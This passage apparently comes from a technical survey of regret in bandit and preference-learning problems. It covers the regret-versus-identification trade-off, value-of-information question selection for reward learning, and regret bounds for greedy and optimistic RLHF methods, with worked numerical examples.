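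A regret minimiser needs far more trials than an efficient explorer to identify the best option with error probability δ. By round t, it has tried each losing option only about log t times, so it needs on the order of 1/δ rounds, whereas an efficient explorer needs a modest multiple of log(1/δ). If δ is one in a million, the regret minimiser needs roughly a million rounds, and the explorer needs a modest multiple of 14.

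Yang and colleagues show that a better algorithm can reduce the number of trials needed for identification but can't remove the conflict with minimizing regret. As the allowed error probability δ shrinks, any method that achieves the minimum regret on every problem needs a number of trials that eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of log(1/δ).

Two options are enough to see why. Suppose their rewards are normally distributed with variance 1 and their averages differ by Δ. After x trials of the better option and y of the worse, the evidence for their order is Δ²xy/(2(x + y)), and the learner can stop when this reaches about log(1/δ). Only the y trials add regret. Extra trials of the better option are free, but they help less and less:

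| Trials of the better option per trial of the worse | Regret, relative to its minimum | Total trials, relative to their minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 2.78 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 25.3 |

Moving from equal trials to three trials of the better option for each trial of the worse one removes two thirds of the avoidable regret and makes the test a third longer. Removing the last few per cent lengthens the test far more.

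The choice of method matters more in other problems. If one option succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent, the method with the fewest trials has about 3.5 times the minimum regret when the error limit δ is very small. Yang and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret reaches the minimum as δ approaches zero. It tosses a biased coin to choose between the current leading option and the strongest challenger. The leading option's share rises very slowly as δ falls, from 62 per cent at one in a million to 82 per cent at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The number of trials exceeds the order of log(1/δ) by less than a factor of (log log(1/δ))².

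Two earlier papers covered parts of this trade-off. Yang and colleagues report that Degenne and colleagues (2019) gave a version of UCB with a parameter that shifts the balance between regret and the number of trials, but gave no lower bounds. Zhong and colleagues (2023) quantified the trade-off for learners with a fixed budget.

With comparisons and strong regret, pairing the best option with itself adds no regret but gives no information. The two goals can still conflict over which rival to use when ruling out an option. In the example where option 1 beats options 2 and 3 with probability 0.7, suppose option 2 beats option 3 with probability 0.75. Ruling out option 3 at the standard for a million rounds takes 168 comparisons with option 1, at a regret of 16.8, or 106 with option 2, at a regret of 21.1. A company that pays annotators by the comparison would choose option 2, while one testing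 a search engine on its users would choose option 1.

### What an observer can learn from a low-regret learner

So far the learner has had access to the rewards or answers. An observer may see only the learner's choices, as when a company tries to work out what a customer values by watching the customer try different products. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) ask how accurately such an observer can estimate the reward of each option.

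Their lower bound applies to success rates between 1/4 and 3/4. For any such problem and any losing option, there is a second problem such that the observer's expected error on that option's reward, in at least one of the two, is no smaller than

(1/16) × min(1/√n, 1)

where n is the expected number of times the learner tries the option in the first problem. This holds even if the observer knows the learner's algorithm and the reward of the best option. The reason is that someone who saw every reward would still have only n noisy readings of that option, and the choices can't contain more information than the rewards behind them.

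With two options, regret is the gap between them multiplied by the number of times the learner tries the worse one. The observer's error is then inversely proportional to the square root of the learner's regret. If the learner tries the worse option about log T times in T rounds, going from a million rounds to a trillion only doubles the number of those trials and lowers the observer's minimum error by about 30 per cent.

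The observer needs the learner to explore, but exploration alone isn't enough. Guo and colleagues give the example of a learner that chooses at random for about T^(2/3) of its T rounds and then settles on the option with the best average. Over a million rounds, it explores for about 10,000, but its choices in those rounds don't depend on the rewards. The observer therefore learns which option had the best average but not how much worse the others were.

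The observer does better with a learner that adapts. One such algorithm tries all remaining options in turn and drops an option once its average is clearly behind. The time of the drop shows how bad the option is. Guo and colleagues construct estimators for this algorithm and for UCB that match the lower bound, but these estimators require knowing how the learner works. Counting how often the learner tried each option is enough to rank the options. However, an observer who knows only that the count is proportional to (log T)/Δ², with an unknown constant, can't recover the gaps no matter how long the run is.

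Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, drop the assumption that the observer knows the algorithm. They assume only that the learner's average regret per round goes to zero, and prove that an observer can then learn nothing in general beyond the best action. For example, a learner that chooses option 1 in every round has no regret whether option 1 is worth 1 and the others nothing or all the options are equally good, so an observer can't tell from its choices which is true.

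The best action itself is easy to follow. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who always copies the learner's previous choice loses in total at most 1 more than the learner. That is enough for imitation, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that it may have little practical use, for instance if someone wants a reward that still leads to good behaviour in a different environment.

A more favourable result holds for learners that are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × estimated reward). If the learner's estimates converge to the true rewards and the observer knows β, the observer can work out the differences in reward from how often the learner chooses each option. With β = 1 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the learner eventually chooses the options 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time, and the logarithm of the ratio between the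 first two frequencies is 1, the difference between their rewards. But this learner keeps choosing inferior options at the same rate, losing an average of 0.42 per round, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

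## Asking only what could change the decision

A learner that keeps its regret low finds out little about the options it rejects. Several methods for choosing questions assume that this does no harm. If nobody will ever have to choose between options B and C, an answer comparing them is useless, and the person could have answered another question instead.

### Four premises

The argument rests on four premises:

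- A person's objective matters only through the decisions it leads to.
- The designer knows which decisions are possible.
- Nobody will use the learned model for anything else.
- Questions are costly.

If all four are true, the learner should ask a question only when the answer could change the decision.

The argument for asking only what could change the decision assumes that an objective matters only through decisions and that the designer can list those decisions in advance. The first premise is hard to deny if "decisions" includes everything anyone will ever do with the answers, because two rewards that lead to the same choice in every possible situation have no practical difference. But nobody can list all of those decisions in advance. The designer can list them if "decisions" means only the choice the system faces now, but the same preferences may also matter elsewhere. Only in narrow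 tasks are both premises true under the same meaning of "decisions".

Choosing between two drugs for a patient may be such a task, but a chatbot developer can't list the responses that later versions will give. One way around this is to keep learning during use. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) describes an assistant that suggests actions to someone working on a new problem and infers that person's objective from what they do next. The assistant thus becomes less uncertain about the decisions that actually arise, which may not happen if a designer elicits the reward first and automates afterwards. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing stock, this advice led to better results than automating with a reward elicited beforehand. But it requires a person who stays involved and can reject a bad suggestion.

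The assumption that nobody will reuse the model is often wrong in robotics. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *Position* that developers use reward models to train robots, to choose actions during operation and to evaluate the results. They compared three such models with human judgments of real robot videos. The models ordered 72 to 77 per cent of pairs as people did on simple picking and placing, but only 52 to 62 per cent on tasks with tools, where guessing would give 50. All three gave high rewards to a video in which a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl that it was told to avoid. Tian and colleagues blame training data that consist mostly of successful behaviour. These models were not learned from decision-focused questions, but such questions also tend to concentrate on good behaviour, so a reward learned from them could have the same weakness if reused as an evaluator.

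Questions nearly always take time or effort, and whether they are worth it depends on the alternative. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR that decides whether to ask about an ambiguous request or act on it at once. In one test with a small language model, REVOIR asked roughly two to six questions per conversation when its answer was final. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, it produced answers of similar quality with two to four questions and corrections combined.

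### The value of information

The idea of asking only what could change the decision has an exact form, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues trace to work by Ronald Howard in 1966. The value of information is the expected improvement in the final decision from asking a question before deciding:

(average over the possible answers of the expected value of the best decision after each answer) − (expected value of the best decision now)

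The value of a question, before subtracting any penalty for asking it, is never negative. The learner can always ignore the answer and keep its original decision, so by its own beliefs it expects to do at least as well as before. The value is positive only if at least one possible answer would make a different decision strictly better.

Suppose a learner has to choose between two policies and believes that the value of policy 1 minus the value of policy 2 is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation 1. If m is positive, it chooses policy 1. Perfect information would let it switch whenever the true difference D is negative, and each switch would gain −D. The value of perfect information is therefore the average of max(−D, 0), which works out as

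φ(m) − m × Φ(−m)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−m) is the probability that policy 2 is better.

| Mean lead of policy 1 | Chance that policy 2 is better | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.399 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.0085 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.0004 |

The standard deviation is 1 in every row, so a learner that asks wherever its uncertainty is greatest would rank all the rows equally. Yet perfect information is worth over 200 times as much with a mean lead of 1 as with a mean lead of 3. If finding out the answer means losing 0.01 in the same units, it is worthwhile only in the first two rows.

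A rare but very bad outcome can make information much more valuable. Suppose policy 1 has a mean lead of 3, but also a 1-in-1,000 chance of a hidden fault that makes it worse than policy 2 by 100. The fault lowers the mean lead only to 2.9, so the learner would still choose policy 1. But perfect information would now avoid a loss of 100 in one case out of 1,000, which adds 0.1 to its value. The total is about 260 times the 0.0004 in the table, and more than perfect information was worth when the mean lead was 1.

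The learner will see this only if its beliefs allow for the fault. Under a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, a difference of −100 is 103 standard deviations from the mean. A learner with those beliefs would value the information at 0.0004 and not ask.

Several questions together can also be worth asking when one alone is not. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that policy 1 is better by 1 and a 35 per cent chance that policy 2 is better by 1. People answer correctly 60 per cent of the time. One answer in favour of policy 2 lowers the learner's confidence in policy 1 to 55 per cent, so it still chooses policy 1. A second lowers it to 45 per cent, and the learner switches to policy 2. Asking one question therefore has no expected benefit, while asking two has an expected benefit of 0.022. A learner that looks only one question ahead would never ask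 the first one. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list as a limitation.

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) applies the value of information to comparisons. Before acting, the robot considers various questions about which of two actions a person prefers. For each question, it estimates how likely each answer is, what it would believe afterwards and how much better its next action would be. It asks the most valuable question, but only if the value is above a threshold. In a simulated driving task, the method scored higher than two simpler rules while asking fewer questions. The robot's calculation, too, assumes that no more questions will follow.

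### Reducing the worst-case regret

An earlier method avoids probabilities. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, consider tasks in which a system moves between states by taking actions. The designer knows how each action changes the state, but knows only upper and lower bounds on each action's reward.

A policy's maximum regret is the largest regret it could have under any reward function within the bounds. The minimax-regret policy is the one whose maximum regret is smallest. The method then works as follows:

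1. Find the minimax-regret policy. The calculation also identifies the reward function under which this policy has its maximum regret, and a rival policy that would be best under that reward function.
2. Stop if the maximum regret is low enough.
3. For each action in each state, multiply the distance between the reward's bounds by how often the chosen policy or the rival takes that action, whichever is more often.
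4. For the action with the highest product, ask whether its reward is above the midpoint of its bounds. Either answer halves the range. Return to step 1.

A person can answer by comparing a certain outcome with a gamble, so nobody has to put a number on a reward.

Suppose a learner must choose one of three options, where A is worth between 6 and 10, B between 4 and 8, and C between 0 and 3. Choosing A has a maximum regret of 2, which occurs if A is worth 6 and B is worth 8. The maximum regret is 6 for B and 10 for C. The learner therefore provisionally chooses A and asks whether A is worth at least 8. If the answer is yes, neither of the other options can be better, and the learner stops. Its maximum regret is now zero, but the total width of the three ranges has fallen only from 11 to 9.

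In experiments on 20 randomly generated tasks with 50 unknown rewards each, the method reduced maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, while the total width of the reward ranges was still 67.8 per cent of its original value. A rule that always asked about the widest range reduced the total width to 15.6 per cent, but regret fell more slowly. The method's policies were already close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the later questions mainly served to prove that they were.

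In a larger task, the system divided computing resources between two servers as demand changed. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the method asked about only 12 per cent of the 900 combinations of state and action. All the answers in these experiments were simulated and error-free. The guarantee of zero regret also applies only to the task as the designer described it, because changing how actions lead from state to state changes which rewards matter.

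### Asking about the difference between two policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) allows for noisy answers by working with probabilities. Its illustrative example is a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can take only four steps, and walls block some routes, so only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and miss the pear, but one collects the apple and the other collects the corn. The robot therefore needs ratings of only the apple and the corn to choose between them, whereas learning the person's tastes in full would require ratings of all four foods.

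The total reward of a policy is the sum of the rewards of the states it visits, each multiplied by how often the policy visits that state. The difference in total reward between two policies therefore doesn't depend on any state that both visit equally often. If the robot's beliefs about the foods' rewards are independent, each with a variance of 1, the difference in reward between the two routes has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple reduces this variance to 1, but an exact rating of the cherry doesn't change it.

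The general method repeats these steps:

1. Draw several reward functions at random from the learner's current beliefs and find a good policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Choose the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question expected to reveal most about that difference.
4. Update the beliefs with the answer.

Lindner and colleagues ask about the size of the difference because it matters little which of two almost equally good policies is better. Steps 2 and 3 don't depend on which policy is ahead, so by themselves they would treat the cases with mean leads of 1 and 3 in the table alike. Step 1 distinguishes them because Policy 2 would come out best in 16 per cent of random draws with a mean lead of 1, but in only 0.13 per cent with a mean lead of 3. In the second case, Policy 2 would rarely become a candidate.

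In one experiment, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The learner asked for 20 ratings of short clips. The table gives the regret of the policy it then trained:

| Way of choosing questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Difference between policies, candidates updated throughout | 2.4 | 2.2 |
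| Difference between policies, candidates chosen once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions to learn about the whole reward worked no better here than choosing them at random. The decision-focused method found much better policies, although its reward model wasn't necessarily more accurate overall.

The results were less clear when Lindner and colleagues used neural networks and 1,400 simulated comparisons. The method learned faster on average across standard movement tasks, but it did worse than asking random questions in a few of them. It also needed about four times as much computing time. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a method designed to find a good policy for one environment may not be the best way to learn a reward for use in others.

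### Rewards that agree where it matters

That last limitation is the starting point for Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. Their learner tries to find the right equivalence class of rewards, and the designer chooses what counts as equivalent. For example, two rewards could be equivalent if they rank a given set of behaviours in the same way. The designer supplies a function f(R, R′) that measures how well two rewards agree in the chosen respect. The learner then picks the question after which two rewards drawn at random from its updated beliefs are expected to agree most. In symbols, it chooses the question that maximises

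Σ over answers q of E[P(q | R) × P(q | R′) × f(R, R′)] / P(q)

Here R and R′ are two independent draws from the current beliefs, P(q | R) is the probability of answer q if R is the true reward, and P(q) is the overall probability of q. Pairs in which both rewards make the answer likely get the most weight. The learner never has to compute an optimal policy, which is an important practical advantage.

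Suppose there are four equally likely rewards, one for each way of ranking A against B and C against D. The system will only ever choose between A and B, so f is 1 if two rewards rank A and B the same way and 0 otherwise. Assume that answers contain no errors. Asking about A and B leaves two rewards that rank A and B the same way, so the question scores 1. Asking about C and D leaves one reward that ranks A higher and one that ranks B higher. Two random draws from these match only half the time, so the question scores 0.5. Both questions halve the number of possible rewards, so a learner that scored questions only by how much information they give about the reward would rate them equally.

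Ellis and colleagues tested whether the method could ask questions in one setting and learn a reward for another:

- In an artificial task, behaviours had 15 features, and the true reward was a weighted sum of them. In the target setting, 10 of the features had a different distribution.
- In a feeding task, the questions showed one model of robot arm, and the reward was for another. The learner had to find out where a patient wanted the spoon.
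- In a writing task, the questions compared comments from a Reddit forum about veterinary advice, and the target was a forum about philosophy. The reward combined measures such as readability, sentiment and relevance.

In all three, the new method learned rewards that agreed better with the true reward in the target setting, by up to 85 per cent, than those learned by a method that maximised information about the reward. However, the answers were simulated even in the writing task, where the "views on writing quality" were random weights on the measures. The designer also specified the target of each transfer beforehand. The method needed no human answers about philosophy comments, but it needed a sample of those comments to define agreement.

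### Work from 2025 and 2026

Much of what a learner finds out about a reward can be irrelevant to a decision. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) describes CRED, a method that designs new environments in order to ask more informative questions. It reports that CRED's learned reward had 84 per cent less error than the best alternative's in a grid world and 97 per cent less on street maps, but that the accuracy of the resulting policies rose by only 5 percentage points and 1 point, respectively. The additional knowledge was of little use to someone who only needs those policies, though it may be much more useful to someone who wants to use the reward elsewhere.

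Some researchers still try to learn the whole reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends information-gain questions to neural-network reward models and uses them to determine the models' parameters.

Medicine comes closer to meeting the argument's premises. Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, consider the choice between two standard drugs for Parkinson's disease, which causes tremor and affects sleep, mood, memory and much else. Their learner asks clinicians which of two patients' outcomes is better overall. It chooses the questions that reveal most about how often one drug's outcome would be preferable to the other's, for patients like those who need treatment. The tests used a simulated clinician and data based on real patients, with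 13 outcomes.

When one drug improved tremor but moderately worsened cognition, the method's regret after 80 comparisons was about a third that of a method designed to predict individual answers, and a quarter that of a method designed to learn the whole preference model. Part of this advantage was temporary, since by 150 comparisons the method designed to predict individual answers estimated the treatment effect with almost the same error. When the drugs led to nearly identical outcomes, all three methods did equally well.

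REVOIR has had its clearest success in a simulated kitchen, where it had to cook for users with unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of its own users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared REVOIR with a version that valued information for its own sake, using ambiguous factual questions. With a small language model, REVOIR's best score was 0.553 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The other version never exceeded 0.540, even when it asked nine. The difference in quality was small, so the main benefit was asking fewer questions.

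Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use questions to fill the gaps left by earlier demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may keep the cup away from the laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot sorts the features of the task into three groups: those the demonstrations covered well, those they covered badly, and those that seem irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards its conclusions about the second, and assumes that the third has almost no weight. As a result, questions chosen to maximise information concentrate on the badly covered features.

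In simulations, this raised the average reward by 13 per cent after five questions compared with standard active learning, and by 30.8 per cent in the best case. In a study with 12 people, the robot also learned more when it told them which feature it was unsure about. But such explanations can narrow the answers too much. In simulations with one badly covered feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because people who attended only to that feature gave no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot named.

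### What goes unasked

All these methods save questions by restricting in advance what could matter:

| Source | What the designer specifies | What the questions neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Regan and Boutilier | The task and the bounds on each reward | Actions that neither the chosen policy nor its rival takes |
| Lindner and colleagues | One environment and initial beliefs about rewards | States that the candidate policies visit equally often |
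| Ellis and colleagues | A sample of behaviour from the target setting | Differences between rewards that don't show up in the sample |
| Giordani and colleagues | Two treatments and a patient population | Trade-offs that matter only for rare patients |
| Merker and colleagues | A list of features | Features that are missing from the list or seem irrelevant |

By design, the method doesn't ask about preferences outside these limits, even when a single question would settle them. Giordani and colleagues warn that the preferences their method learns may be less accurate for groups that are rare in the target population. The method scores each question by the average information it gives across patients, so a question that helps with only 1 patient in 100 counts for a hundredth as much as one that helps equally with everyone. This is reasonable if the aim is to improve the average decision,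 but it means the system learns least about the preferences of patients with unusual needs.

The restrictions can also be wrong for the decision at hand. Merker and colleagues note that any error in sorting the features carries over into the robot's beliefs. The robot asks few questions about a feature it wrongly treats as irrelevant, so the mistake may go uncorrected. A similar problem arises when a learner bases its list of plausible policies on its own beliefs. If a few early answers make a good policy look hopeless, it drops off the list, and later questions no longer test it. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) warns that a learner that asks only about the current best solution may get stuck on one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. In the corridor experiment, regret was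 about three times as high for one robot and more than five times as high for the other when the learner never updated its list.

A learner that aims to identify the whole objective can also miss things, because it can ask only about features in its model and may run out of questions before it reaches the ones that matter. Decision-focused methods further restrict it to questions that could change the decision. This restriction is harmless as long as the designer has described the future use correctly. If not, the damage depends on what changes and whether the system can still ask questions.

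Designers can loosen the restriction by including more possible uses. Lindner and colleagues suggest looking for a reward that leads to good policies across a range of environments, and the target sample in the method of Ellis and colleagues could cover several settings. But each addition brings back some of the questions the method was meant to avoid. If the food-collecting robot might also have to work on a second map, where it must choose between the cherry and the pear, it needs all four ratings again.

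## Regret guarantees for language models trained on comparisons

Decision-focused learners choose each question deliberately, but developers of language models usually sample responses from the current model, ask people which of two is better, retrain the model and repeat. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, call this passive exploration, because any variety in the questions comes from the model's randomness.

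In theory, the procedure is a dueling bandit whose options are text responses. Each round has one prompt, two responses and one answer. A learned reward replaces the preference matrix. The learner picks a policy that generates the responses, rather than picking a pair directly.

### The benchmark for regret

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse a simple version of this procedure:

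1. For a new prompt, the current policy writes one response and the base policy writes the other.
2. A person picks the better response.
3. The learner refits the reward to all the answers so far.
4. The next policy is the KL-regularised optimum for the fitted reward.

This is greedy sampling. The learner acts as if its current estimate were correct and makes no special effort to try uncertain responses.

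Regret in this setting is the shortfall from the KL-regularised optimum for the true reward, which need not be the best possible response. If μ is the current policy, π_r is that optimum and β is the optimisation pressure, one round adds

(1/β) × KL(μ ‖ π_r)

In the earlier example, where the base policy nearly always writes summaries in style C, the optimum at β = 5 still produces C 65 per cent of the time. A learner that matches this optimum has no regret, although its average reward is 0.31 and always producing A would give 1.10.

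The base policy's response in step 1 doesn't count towards regret either. If it counted at half weight, as in strong regret, it would add 0.038 per round in this example, and total regret would grow linearly with the number of rounds. A developer who shows both responses to real users may therefore incur much more regret than the theorem's bound.

### Why greedy sampling works

In an ordinary bandit, a greedy learner can drop the best option after a few unlucky trials and never correct the mistake. The usual remedy is optimism, which means adding a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB does.

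Wu and colleagues prove that greedy sampling needs no such bonus. For rewards between 0 and 1, its total regret over T rounds is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most on the order of

exp(β) × d × log(NT/δ)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d measures how much new comparisons can still differ from earlier ones. The candidates must include the true reward.

Part of the explanation is that small errors in the reward cause very little regret. If the fitted rewards have errors with variance v across the responses the policy produces, the regret of a round is roughly βv/2. At β = 5, errors of about 0.1 cause a regret of 0.025 per round, and halving the errors cuts that regret to a quarter. The squared error falls roughly as 1/t after t comparisons, and the sum of 1/t over a million rounds is about 14. If regret were proportional to the error itself, which falls roughly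 as 1/√t, the sum would be about 2,000.

Unlike the log T bounds for dueling bandits, this bound doesn't depend on the gaps between options. A regularised policy can give substantial probability to each of two nearly equal responses, so a small error in ranking them hardly changes the policy's behaviour.

The other part of the explanation is that the penalty stops the policy from abandoning any response. Suppose all rewards, true or fitted, lie between 0 and R. The regularised solution multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(βr)/Z. Both exp(βr) and its average Z lie between 1 and exp(βR), so the new probability is between exp(−βR) and exp(βR) times the base probability. Suppose the base policy produces three responses equally often, and after some unlucky answers the learner gives the best response a reward of 0 and the others 1. At β = 5, the policy still produces the best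 response about once in 300 draws, so people can correct the mistake.

Greedy sampling can also work without Bradley–Terry preferences. Wu and colleagues prove log T regret for general preferences, where the target is a policy that no other policy beats once the penalty is applied to both. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) allow cyclic preferences and many penalties other than KL. Their regret bound grows as (log T)², provided the available responses have sufficiently varied features. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) obtain log T regret for another broad family of penalties, but with an optimistic learner.

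### How large the probability ratio can get

The guarantee that no response disappears can be very weak. The table shows the largest possible change in a response's probability, and how long the current policy might take to produce a response that the base policy gives 1 per cent of the time:

| Reward range R | Pressure β | Largest ratio, exp(βR) | Average draws until the response appears, at worst |
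|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 270 |
| 1 | 5 | 148 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 22,000 | 2.2 million |
| 1 | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10²³ |

The last row is plausible. Li and Yan (2025) note in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the best penalty weight reported for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human comparisons, was about 0.01 to 0.02. That corresponds to a β of 50 to 100.

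The factor exp(β) in Wu and colleagues' regret bound comes from this ratio, and they describe it as the penalty for not using optimism. At β = 50, the bound is too large to be informative about a realistic training run. In their simulations, with six responses and β = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than the optimistic methods. This supports the theory where the ratio is small but is little evidence about strong optimisation.

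### Bounded regret for the top-ranked response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that a greedy learner's total regret can stay bounded however long it runs. This result uses a different measure, temperature-zero regret, which counts only the loss from the response that the fitted reward ranks highest, not from the responses the policy samples to collect feedback. The learner can therefore keep testing alternatives without adding to its regret, much as it can under weak regret.

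The proof assumes that the best response to every prompt leads all the others by at least a fixed margin. The fitted reward can then rank a wrong response first only if it predicts people's answers noticeably worse than the true reward does. The probability that the data favour such a reward falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, and the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite.

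The bound can still be large. Kang's learner draws both responses from the current policy, so a particular pair can become rarer by the square of the ratio in the table. The bound on total regret includes the square of this factor, which at R = 1 and β = 5 is 148⁴, or about 480 million.

The margin assumption is also demanding, because it applies to every reward the learner might fit as well as to the true one. The weights of a neural network can usually change gradually from a reward that favours A to one that favours B, and at some point A and B tie. Kang's simulation doesn't fully meet the condition, since the rewards it could fit include one that gives every response the same value. Kang also tried randomly generated problems until one, the 47th, had a wide enough margin under the true reward. On that problem, with six responses and β between 1 and 3, temperature-zero regret was close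 to zero well before round 100.

A learner that ranks the best response first has no temperature-zero regret, even if it knows little about the other responses and ranks them in the wrong order. According to Kang, this is why greedy training can look so efficient, since finding the best response is easier than getting the whole policy right.

### Where low regret identifies the reward

Under KL-regularised regret, in contrast, the learner has to know the order of B and C, because it must produce each with the right probability. Regret is zero only if the current policy equals the regularised optimum, and two rewards have the same optimum only if they differ by a constant for each prompt. A learner with no regret has therefore identified the reward, up to that constant, for every response the base policy can produce.

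Kang proves a matching lemma about the training loss. The expected loss of a fitted reward exceeds that of the true reward by the average KL divergence between the true and predicted answer probabilities. If the excess is zero, the predictions are right for every pair that the base policy can produce. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those probabilities determine all the differences in reward, so the goals of low regret and identification coincide on the base policy's support.

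The three-option example shows how different this is from minimising strong regret. At β = 10, the optimal policy produces A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.85, 0.13 and 0.01. If both responses come from this policy, they are B and C in 0.38 per cent of rounds, or about 3,800 times in a million. That is enough to estimate the probability that B beats C to within about 0.015. In a run of the same length, RMED2 would be guaranteed to compare each pair only about eight times. The extra information comes from continuing to produce B and C, which reduces the average reward by 0.07 per round compared with always producing A. KL-regularised regret does not count this reduction.

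The lemma concerns the expected loss, which corresponds to unlimited data. A language model normally gives every string some positive probability, so in principle the lemma covers all of them. But suppose the base policy produces a response once in a million draws, and the learner overestimates its reward by 3. The learner then predicts that this response has a 95 per cent chance of beating an equally good one, when the true chance is 50 per cent. If people compare only samples from the base policy, it takes about 1.8 million comparisons on average before their answers are 20 times as likely under the true reward as under the learner's estimate.

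Retraining between rounds corrects this overestimate much faster. At β = 5, an error of +3 multiplies the response's weight by about 3.3 million, so the next policy may produce it most of the time and people will soon judge it. An error of −3 divides the weight by the same factor, so the current policy almost never produces the response and the mistake can last for a very long time. This mistake also adds almost no regret, provided the true optimum would rarely produce the response either. A low-regret learner's reward estimates are therefore least reliable for responses that it underrates and that the base policy rarely produces.

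### When optimism keeps the learner away from the best response

Li and Yan show that a bonus for uncertainty can make matters worse, even though it seems a natural way to find such responses. They study VPO, a method that draws both responses from the current policy. When it refits the reward, it favours rewards under which the learner could gain most over a fixed comparison policy.

Suppose there are three responses, which the base policy produces equally often. Response 1 has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. The fixed comparison policy mostly produces response 1. If response 1 doesn't appear in the first round, that round provides no evidence about its reward. The bonus then pushes the fitted reward of response 1 to the bottom of the allowed range and that of at least one other response to the top, because this maximizes the possible gain over the comparison policy. The next policy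 produces response 1 with probability less than exp(−βR), so it nearly always compares responses 2 and 3, which again provides no evidence about response 1.

Li and Yan prove that, if βR is at least 3, this continues for exp(βR)/2 rounds with a probability of at least 16 per cent. That is about 11,000 rounds for βR = 10 and 243 million for βR = 20. They also prove that the learner loses at least 0.5 per round during this time, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

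Li and Yan show that drawing the second response from a fixed policy, such as the base policy, does not always solve the problem. They interpret two other optimistic methods, XPO and SELM, as using a fixed policy in this way. Suppose the base policy nearly always gives a response with a reward of 0, while two rare responses have rewards of 10 and 8. Against the usual response, the better one loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and the other about once in 3,000, so these comparisons provide very little information about which is better. A direct comparison would favour the better one 88 per cent of the time, and 11 such comparisons would be enough to rank them with 95 per cent confidence. If the base policy gives each of the rare responses once in 10,000 draws, Li and Yan's theorem implies that, with a probability of at least 1 in 64, the loss is at least 0.01 per round for 10,000 rounds.

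These results are consistent with the log T bounds, because a bound of exp(βR) × log T allows a learner to do badly for about exp(βR) rounds before its regret levels off. Wu and colleagues' greedy learner also draws its second response from the base policy, but they assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no response beats another more than 73 per cent of the time. With a larger range of rewards, greedy sampling would produce the same uninformative comparisons.

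### Comparing responses of similar quality

The exponential dependence on the reward range arises because a comparison gives little information about rewards when one response is much better than the other. Raising one reward by 0.1 changes the predicted probability by 2.5 percentage points if the two rewards were equal, but by less than 0.0005 percentage points if they already differed by 10. The learner therefore needs to compare each response with others of similar quality.

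Li and Yan's solution is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that the comparison responses improve as the policy does. They also measure the possible gain relative to the current policy instead of a fixed one. For a finite set of responses to a single prompt, they prove a regret bound that grows as T^((β+1)/(2β+1)) and only polynomially with the reward range and the number of responses. At β = 1, the dependence on T is T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds, compared with about 14 for log T. They conjecture that removing the exponential factor unavoidably makes regret grow faster with T.

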